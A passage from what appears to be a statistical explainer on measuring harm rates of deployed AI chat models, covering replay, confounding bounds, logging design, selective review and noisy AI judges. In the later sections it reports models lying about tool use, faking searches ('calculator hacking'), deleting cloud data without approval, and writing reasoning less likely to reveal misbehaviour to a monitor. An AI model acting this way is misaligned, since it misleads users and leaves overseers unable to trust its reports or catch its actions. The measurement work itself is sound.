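the average of r(x, M) over replayed outputs M from model a,

where r(x, m) is the average outcome in the experiment when users in context x received output m. Averaging over contexts then gives the model's overall value, which is the harm rate if Y records harm. The log doesn't appear in the formula at all.

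The outcomes have to come from the experiment because users in the log chose which model to use. In the distress example, 30% of the logged users who read B's answers to sensitive prompts were distressed. If the operator assigned models at random, the share would be 50%, as it is among all sensitive prompts. Knowing exactly what B wrote doesn't correct for this difference in who read it.

The theorem covers only models included in the experiment, and for each of these the plain average of its randomised records is already a valid estimate of its overall value. Unlike that average, replay also uses the outcome observed for one model's output to help score similar outputs from the others, which matters when the experiment is small.

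The theorem has five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random.
- Replayed outputs have the same distribution as live ones, and the experiment could have produced any of them.
- Given the context, output and hidden state, the outcome follows the same pattern in the log, the experiment and deployment.
- The hidden state doesn't affect the output once the context and model are fixed, which restricts the method to single-round, stateless generation.
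- The contexts in the experiment represent the traffic of interest.

An experiment on volunteers could easily break the last of these, for instance if distressed users were less likely to sign up.

### What the log added

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the log to estimate r. They tested them on 48 news articles, with one stored summary of each article from each of 20 summarising systems. A language model had rated every summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Jin and Syrgkanis simulated the users and sampled both the "log" and the "experiment" from the same real summaries.

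The table summarises results from 48 settings, each a combination of data size, confounding strength and scoring rule. Regret is how far the recommended system falls short of the best one for each held-out article. The last column gives the average percentage by which a method's regret exceeded that of the best method in the same setting.

| Method | Use of the log | Use of the experiment | Average rank | Excess regret |
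|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pooled with the experiment | Pooled, and sets the log's weight | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Fits the outcome model | None | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | None | Fits the outcome model | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Fits a baseline | Corrects the baseline | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Fits a baseline, then pooled to correct it | Pooled to correct the baseline | 4.40 | 24.0% |
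| Representation-EXP | Supplies features | Fits the outcome model on them | 5.62 | 77.6% |

OBS-Only came second although it ignores the experiment, so the confounding in this benchmark didn't badly distort the choice of system.

The errors in each system's average score are more relevant to a harm-rate estimate. The next table gives their root mean squared values on a scale from 0 to 1, with 20,000 log records and averaged over experiments of 100, 200 and 800 records. The doubly robust version calculates its correction from the experimental records.

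| Method | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| OBS-Only | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| CVCI | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| Representation-EXP | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| EXP-Only | 0.084 | 0.161 |

Representation-EXP, the worst method for recommending a system, was the best at estimating average scores. The doubly robust correction made three of the four methods worse, probably because the experiment had only 100 records. With 20 systems chosen at random, that is about five records per system, each with a weight of 20. At 800 records, the correction reduced the error of OBS-Only from 0.048 to 0.031 and that of CVCI to 0.033. In a separate simulation with strong self-selection and a deliberately crude outcome model, it reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.015 with 3,200 experimental records. The correction is therefore worthwhile when the outcome model is badly biased and the experiment is large enough to measure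 the bias.

The usefulness of log-derived features also depends on the outcome being measured. In a benchmark of software patches, Representation-EXP was competitive when the score mostly reflected the size and focus of a patch. Methods that used logged outcomes did better once whether the patch fixed the bug made up more than about a quarter of the score's weight. Features learned from ordinary user feedback could fail in the same way if they contain little information about a rare harm.

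Neither benchmark measured harms, and the smallest error at any experiment size, 0.019, is more than six times the running example's harm rate. Jin and Syrgkanis say that deployment decisions should still be confirmed by a live randomised evaluation.

### Long conversations and memory

Replay fails when the user's hidden state can influence what the model writes, as it can in a conversation through the user's next message. A distressed user who gets a curt first answer from A may give up, whereas a warmer answer from B might have led to a disclosure and then to a second reply that caused harm. The log contains only the message that followed A's answer, so an operator who replays B on that transcript has it respond to a conversation that would never have taken place.

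Memory is easier to handle if it is logged. When a model draws on stored notes about a user, those notes are part of its input, and the operator can save them with the rest of the context. If the operator didn't save them, the same prompt can produce different outputs for different users for reasons missing from the log, and the replayed outputs will have the wrong distribution.

Randomisation still works in both cases. An operator can assign one model at random for a whole conversation and record whether the conversation ended in harm. Averaging these outcomes for each model requires no replay and no assumption about how the user's state affects later turns, but it uses only the conversations that the model conducted.

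### A range for an assumed amount of confounding

Without an experiment, the operator can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how far the estimate would move if hidden confounding had a given strength. Zhao and colleagues trace the first formal example to Cornfield and colleagues, who examined in 1959 whether a genetic predisposition could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. They found that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which seemed unlikely.

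The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, assumes that, among prompts with the same recorded features, knowing the hidden factor would change the odds of choosing B by at most a factor of Λ (lambda). These odds are the probability of B divided by the probability of A. Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding. In the distress example, the largest change is from 0.1/0.9 to 0.06/0.94, a factor of about 1.7.

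With Λ = 2, the bounds for the running example can be worked out by hand. A B record's weight is one plus the inverse of its odds. On sensitive prompts the modelled odds are 1 to 9, so the weight is 10. The true odds could be anywhere from 1 to 18 up to 2 to 9, so the weight could be anything from 5.5 to 19. On ordinary prompts the weight of 2 could be anything from 1.5 to 3. In a million interactions, B's 200 harms on sensitive prompts and 450 on ordinary ones give

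lowest: 200 × 5.5 + 450 × 1.5 = 1,775

highest: 200 × 19 + 450 × 3 = 5,150.

The harm rate is therefore between about 0.0018 and 0.0052, which includes the 0.0037 of the distress example.

Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, show that Zhao and colleagues' self-normalised bounds are almost always too wide. In the running example, those bounds would be 0.0012 and 0.0070. The upper bound gives every harmless record the smallest permitted weight, so the weights add up to about 733,000, although there were a million prompts. The true propensities couldn't produce that total, because their weights must reproduce the recorded traffic.

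The simple bounds are sharp here, meaning that the same assumption cannot give a narrower range. If the 200 harmful sensitive records each have a weight of 19, the 9,800 harmless ones represent the remaining prompts with an average weight of 9.8, which the assumption allows.

Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, give a doubly robust version. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can be computed from the same outcome model and propensities as the ordinary estimate. When harm is rare, the formula becomes simple. B's observed harms amount to 0.00065 of all prompts, and this part is certain. The doubly robust estimate of the harm B would have caused on A's prompts is 0.00225 of all prompts. Hidden confounding can divide or multiply only this second number by Λ:

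0.00065 + 0.00225 / Λ to 0.00065 + 0.00225 × Λ.

| Λ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 1.5 | 0.0022 | 0.0040 |
| 2 | 0.0018 | 0.0052 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0074 |
| 5 | 0.0011 | 0.0119 |

Calibrating the propensities can still improve the 0.00225 figure, which depends on the recorded features, but it can't reduce Λ. The intervals around these bounds are valid under the same product-rate conditions as those around the ordinary doubly robust estimate.

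The bounds also don't account for sampling error. To include it, Zhao and colleagues recompute both bounds in each bootstrap sample, then take a low percentile of the lower bounds and a high percentile of the upper bounds. With 100,000 records and Λ = 2, extending each end by 1.96 standard errors would widen the range for simple weighting to roughly 0.0013 to 0.0069.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting better data when it is wide, but this advice depends on the assumed limit, which can't be determined from the log. A recorded feature can serve as a rough benchmark. If the operator had ignored whether prompts were sensitive, the propensity on sensitive prompts would have been 0.46 instead of 0.1, which changes the odds by a factor of nearly 8. If distress influenced the choice of model that strongly, the upper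 bound would be about 0.018.

It is often more useful to find the largest Λ at which the decision still holds. If the operator would retire A only when B's harm rate is below 0.004, that Λ is about 1.5. The operator can then consider whether distress, or anything else unrecorded, could plausibly shift the odds by that factor. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this caution to the choice of policy by selecting the one with the best worst case for a given Λ.

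If users can switch models at every turn, the ranges soon become useless. With Λ of only 1.1, the weight of a sensitive turn could be anywhere from 9.2 to 10.9. Over 20 turns, the largest possible product of the weights is about 31 times the smallest. Namkoong and colleagues show that even slight confounding at each decision can cause bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and they obtain informative bounds only by assuming that a single decision is confounded. That assumption fits a user who picks a model once, at the start of a conversation. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) derives bounds for repeated confounding, but it assumes that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step, and distress usually lasts from one message to the next.

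### Randomising on purpose

An operator can remove the confounding by choosing the model at random on some of the traffic and saving the probability of each draw. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, point out that this design guarantees there is no confounding. The saved probability applies to the model drawn. If users can switch back afterwards, grouping records by the model they ended up using would reintroduce the confounding.

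Douglas and colleagues ask which logging probabilities give the most precise weighted estimate. If the designer knows neither the target policy nor the outcome rates, equal probabilities for every option minimise the worst-case error. But equal probabilities can require far more records. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a logging policy concentrated on the ten most promising options were as informative as 100,000 records logged with equal probabilities.

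If the target policy π and the outcome rates h are known, the best design chooses each option with probability proportional to

π(a | x) × √h(x, a).

This design samples more often where the measured outcome is common. Douglas and colleagues have in mind a streaming service, where the outcome is a user playing the recommendation, and they prove that the design produces at least as many plays as the target policy would. When the outcome is harm, the design therefore produces at least as much harm as the target policy would.

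For example, suppose A harms users on 0.5% of sensitive prompts and B on 2%, and the target policy would choose between them with equal probability. The most precise design uses B for two-thirds of these prompts. Compared with running the target policy, it reduces the variance on these prompts by about 10% but raises the harm rate during logging from 1.25% to 1.5%. Few operators would accept that trade-off. The derivation of this design also covers only pure weighting, so the design may not be the best one for a doubly robust estimate.

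If the target is "always B", the most precise design is to run B. A relative error of 20% requires about 25 harms, so B would have to answer about 8,600 randomly chosen prompts. If A's harm rate on ordinary prompts is the same as B's, A would have caused about 12 harms on those 8,600 prompts, so the experiment would cause about 13 more.

Using B on a smaller share of prompts spreads these harms over a longer period but doesn't reduce the number of harms needed for a given precision. The slower pace gives the operator time to investigate each harm and stop early. Douglas and colleagues also describe Wan, Kveton and Song's 2022 work on "safe" logging, which keeps the average outcome during logging above a fixed fraction of a baseline. A limit on the average wouldn't necessarily protect distressed users, because a large increase in harm to a small group changes the average very little.

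The operator could protect distressed users by detecting distress and never assigning them to B, but then overlap would fail for the group that B harms most. In the distress example, B's measured harm rate on the remaining 950,000 prompts would be about 0.0014, while its rate on all traffic would be 0.0037. The experiment would support using B for everyone else, but estimating its harm rate for distressed users would require another source, such as expert review of replies that no user receives.

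## Harm rates measured in live traffic: selective review, faulty labels and rare events

Developers that publish harm rates from live traffic have rarely used importance weights. They sample conversations at random, or replay old conversations through a new model, and have another AI model label the results. These methods avoid most problems with propensities. But faulty labels can still distort the rate, and the worst harms may be too rare to appear in the sample or may happen after the conversation ends.

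### Published rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. For signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, so the choice of denominator changes the figure sevenfold. These rates measure how often sensitive conversations occur, while for harmful answers OpenAI published only relative changes. An update to GPT-5 cut undesirable replies in live traffic by about 65% in conversations about mental health and about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. Without a starting rate, nobody outside the company can convert these reductions into harm rates. OpenAI gave no intervals, did not describe how it sampled or weighted the messages, and warned that the estimates could change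 materially.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring harm to users. It analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest. In 0.076% of conversations, there was severe potential for the assistant to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. In 0.048% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on one.

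That interval accounts only for sampling error. The small model kept almost 90% of the conversations that showed moderate or severe signs of the problems under study. If it discarded a tenth of the cases in which users adopted distorted beliefs, the corrected rate would be 0.053%, just above the top of the interval. The larger model's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but an error of one level can turn "moderate" into "severe".

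Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines excessive validation and praise in conversations where users wanted advice about their lives. Such conversations made up about 6% of a random sample of a million, so to convert a rate within that group to a share of all traffic, you divide it by about 17.

The most detailed live rates come from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four OpenAI models between August 2025 and March 2026, and used GPT-5 Thinking to check the final reply in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, they found 3.7 violations of the self-harm policy and 63.4 of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies. Their charts show one standard error around each rate.

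Sharma's and Williams's teams both drew random samples, so neither needed propensity weights. But a random sample represents only the traffic it was drawn from. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and weighting the sampled records cannot make them represent this excluded traffic.

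### Forecasts checked against deployment

Williams and colleagues also tested whether a developer can forecast these rates before release. They took a random user message from an earlier model's traffic, kept the conversation up to that point, and had the new model write the next reply. This method also needs no weights. After release, they ran the same graders on the new model's live traffic.

The table compares some of the team's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the live rates, all per 100,000 replies. They froze these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the live results.

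| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as fact what the model doubted | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

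The replay correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would roughly triple. It was off by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases.

Overall, the replay did about as well as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more useful where behaviour had changed, coming closer to the live rate in eight of the 11 categories where that rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

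Sampling error explains little of the largest error. A rate of 35.2 per 100,000 corresponds to about 250 cases in the live sample, and chance would change that count by only about 6%. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the results with its live traffic. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An interval based only on the number of replayed conversations would therefore have been much too narrow.

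The live rates also typically varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI had also changed system prompts during that time. A forecast made from several months of old traffic may be accurate for those months but miss the rate in the week after release.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a similar replay for GPT-6 Astra, using 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An automatic monitor found severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of the older GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). Counting sampling error alone, the 95% interval for Astra's rate is about 0.04% to 0.09%. OpenAI presented the result as a signal about internal use and did not compare it with live rates.

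The labels may also have favoured Astra. The monitor judged the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 and 57, a fall of 30% instead of 53%.

### Selective review

Finding rare harms by reading random conversations takes a lot of reading, so an operator may prefer to review suspicious ones more often. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of a million conversations. Reviewers read half of the flagged ones and one in a thousand of the rest. Harm occurs in 10% of flagged conversations and 0.1% of the others.

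| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful | 1,000 | 990 | 1,990 |
| Reviewed | 5,000 | 990 | 5,990 |
| Harms found, on average | 500 | 0.99 | 501 |
| Weight | 2 | 1,000 | |
| Weighted harms | 1,000 | 990 | 1,990 |

The true harm rate is 0.199%. Among the reviewed conversations it is about 8.4%, or 42 times as high, because reviewers mostly read flagged conversations. Weighting each reviewed conversation by one over its chance of review brings the average estimate back to 0.199%.

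This is the easiest case for weighting. The operator chose the review probabilities and can record them, so they don't need to be estimated. They depend only on the flag, which is in the log, so there is no hidden confounding. Every conversation had some chance of review, so there is overlap.

The recorded probability has to account for every step from selection to a finished label. If reviewers skip long conversations, and harmful ones tend to be long, the true chance of a label is lower than the recorded one for the conversations most likely to be harmful. Counting unfinished reviews would show that some labels are missing, but not how many of the skipped conversations were harmful.

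Even with exact probabilities, the estimate is imprecise. Each harm found among the 990 unflagged conversations counts as 1,000 harms and raises the estimate by 0.001, half the true rate. Reviewers would find none in 37% of samples, giving an estimate of about 0.001. They would find one in another 37%, giving about 0.002, and two or more in the rest. The standard error is about 0.001, and almost all of it comes from the unflagged group.

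As in the running example, even a perfect outcome model would barely reduce this error. Changing which conversations are reviewed would help more. A simple random sample of 5,990 conversations would have a standard error of about 0.0006, lower than the selective design's. The most precise split of the same number of reviews between flagged and unflagged conversations would send only about 520 to flagged ones, for a standard error of about 0.0004. The original split is good for finding harmful conversations so that someone can act on them, but it is a poor way to measure the harm rate.

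Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe another Pinterest system, which has used recorded sampling probabilities every day for more than a year. It estimates the share of views that went to content violating a policy. In the usual set-up, an item's chance of selection is proportional to

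views × (risk score + ε),

where ε is a small constant that keeps low-scoring items in the draw. With ε = 0.01, an item with a score of 0.5 is about 25 times as likely to be drawn as an equally popular one with a score of 0.01. If the risk score becomes less accurate, the interval typically widens but the inverse weights still prevent bias, because the score decides only which items to label and never serves as the label.

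Dobi and colleagues let the score influence selection only as much as needed to get enough violations in the sample, and they require the effective sample size to stay above a target. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not those rates.

### Faulty labels

Correct propensities don't repair labels. In the running example, "always B" has a true harm rate of 0.0029. Suppose an automatic judge has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of harmful answers, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it passes 99% of harmless ones. It would flag

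0.90 × 0.0029 + 0.01 × 0.9971 = 0.0126

of B's answers, more than four times the true rate. A weighted estimate with perfect propensities would settle on 0.0126 too, because the weights make the labelled answers represent all traffic, mistakes included.

For a rare harm, false alarms matter far more than missed cases. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the violation rate and the judge's false-alarm rate are both 0.1%, so about half of what the judge flags is harmless.

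Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges. Solving the equation above for the true rate gives

harm rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the right values this is 0.0026 / 0.89, or 0.0029. The next table shows what happens if the operator has the wrong specificity.

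| Assumed specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
| 98.7% | −0.0005 |
| 98.8% | 0.0007 |
| 99.0% (correct) | 0.0029 |
| 99.2% | 0.0051 |
| 99.4% | 0.0074 |

An error of 0.2 percentage points in the specificity raises the estimate by 77%, whereas assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would raise it by only 13%, to 0.0033.

Measuring specificity this accurately takes many trusted labels. If the judge were tested on 10,000 harmless answers, the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points for the false-alarm rate and about 0.11 for the corrected harm rate. If people instead labelled 10,000 random answers and ignored the judge, the standard error of the harm rate would be 0.05 percentage points. At this harm rate, and with a judge of 99% specificity, the operator would get a more precise estimate by labelling random answers than by using the same number of labels to measure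 the judge's specificity.

The judge is more useful for choosing which answers people label. It would flag about 12,600 of a million answers from B, and about a fifth of those would be harmful. If people labelled roughly 2,300 of the flagged answers and 7,700 of the others, chosen at random within each group, the weighted estimate would have a standard error of about 0.0002. This takes the same 10,000 labels and doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

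The correction can still change a conclusion when the labelled category is more common. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a model flagged substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 British police logs. After human reviewers checked a sample and the researchers adjusted for the model's errors, the estimate was 5.0% (95% interval 3.7% to 6.5%).

Like a calibrated judge, the correction can fail when an operator fits it on one model's answers and applies it to another's. Suppose the judge's specificity was 99.2% on model A's answers but is 99.0% on B's, perhaps because B writes more bluntly. An operator who applied A's figure to B would estimate B's harm rate at 0.0051. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same point about a correction based on 288 audited records, noting that a larger audit would narrow the interval but the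 correction would still assume that the audited records resemble the target ones.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it let outside researchers study Claude conversations through a tool that keeps the text private. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only totals. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

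Selective review can cause the same mismatch within a single log. If a judge makes more mistakes on high-risk content, an error rate measured mostly on flagged conversations won't apply to all traffic. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the validation sample with the same recorded probabilities as the main sample and weighting it the same way.

Human labels also contain errors. When clinicians rated replies about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance for OpenAI, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. For these topics, the definition of harm may be less certain than any part of the weighting.

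### When reviewers find nothing

If a random sample of n independent records contains no harm, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. It holds because a harm with rate p is absent from the whole sample with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n. With 100,000 conversations the limit is 0.003%. OpenAI gave the same figure for the rarest event that its replay of 100,000 WildChat conversations could be expected to catch.

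The usual standard error is far too small in this situation, and a bootstrap would do no better. In 37% of samples from the selective review example, reviewers find 500 harms among the flagged conversations and none among the unflagged ones. The estimate is then 0.0010, and the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.0009 to 0.0011, because the unflagged group seems to have no variation. The true rate is nearly twice the upper limit, so the interval's coverage can't be better than 63%, even though every propensity is exact.

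By the rule of three, the harm rate among unflagged conversations could be as high as 3/990, or 0.3%. Adding the flagged harms gives an upper limit of about 0.4% for all traffic. The resulting range is much wider, but it includes the true rate.

The rule of three bounds only the rate of failures that the reviewer or judge can detect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, using 100 generated conversations. The automatic quality check failed none of them, which on its own would suggest a failure rate below about 3%, but human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The check reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. A judge's written notes often described the defects, but the check never used those notes. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't help here, because a check that never flags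 anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, which makes the formula divide zero by zero.

Williams and colleagues set a more cautious upper limit on the rate of new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. They assumed that their audit would notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations, and allowed for up to ten such types. The resulting limit was 2.9 per 100,000, nearly seven times the rule-of-three limit for a single type that the audit always recognised.

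No practical random sample can measure the rarest harms. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling risky prompts in future replays and then correcting for it. The correction would again require importance weights, but the operator would set and record the probabilities behind them. Oversampling would still miss failures on prompts that users began sending only after the new model arrived.

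### Harms that the logs don't contain

Some harms happen after the conversation. For example, a user may act on bad advice, regret it and never tell the assistant. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their rates of adopted beliefs and regretted actions as likely lower bounds. If only one in five of the harms in the running example appeared in the log, the measured rate would be 0.0006 instead of 0.0029, and neither better propensities nor a better judge would reveal the rest.

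Comparisons between models can also be biased. If users harmed by model B tend to leave, while users harmed by model A come back and complain, B will look safer than it is.

OpenAI has noted that some risks become clear only over time, with signals spread across many messages. The graders in Williams and colleagues' study labelled only the final reply, so they could miss a harm that built up gradually over many replies.

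Outside sources can show that such harms may exist, but they rarely give a rate. A California court has combined mental-health lawsuits about ChatGPT into one proceeding. These are allegations, and the number of people who sue depends on much more than the number harmed. User reports are also a poor substitute for a measured rate. Dobi and colleagues found that confirmed reports correlated only weakly with the measured share of views that went to violating content.

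An operator could instead contact a random sample of users some weeks later and ask what happened. The operator would know each user's probability of being invited, but not their probability of replying. If harmed users were half as likely to reply as others, the survey would give a harm rate of about 0.0015 instead of 0.0029. Because the harm itself affects who replies, adjusting for the logged data would correct the estimate only to the extent that those data predict who was harmed.

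Harm can also depend on who the user is. A reply that recommends ibuprofen is fine for most people but may be dangerous for someone with kidney disease who didn't mention it. A judge that sees only the text has to give both cases the same label. Labeling the reply with a probability partly solves this. If 2% of the people who send such a prompt have a condition that makes the advice harmful, the outcome is 0.02 instead of 0 or 1, and all of the estimators can use that value. The operator needs an outside source for the 2%.

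The overall rate also depends on the share of conversations that involve vulnerable users. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. If a model caused harm in 10% of these conversations and in no others, its harm rate would be about 0.0003. If their share of the traffic doubled, the rate would double with no change in the model. More coding conversations would lower the published rate without making any vulnerable user safer.
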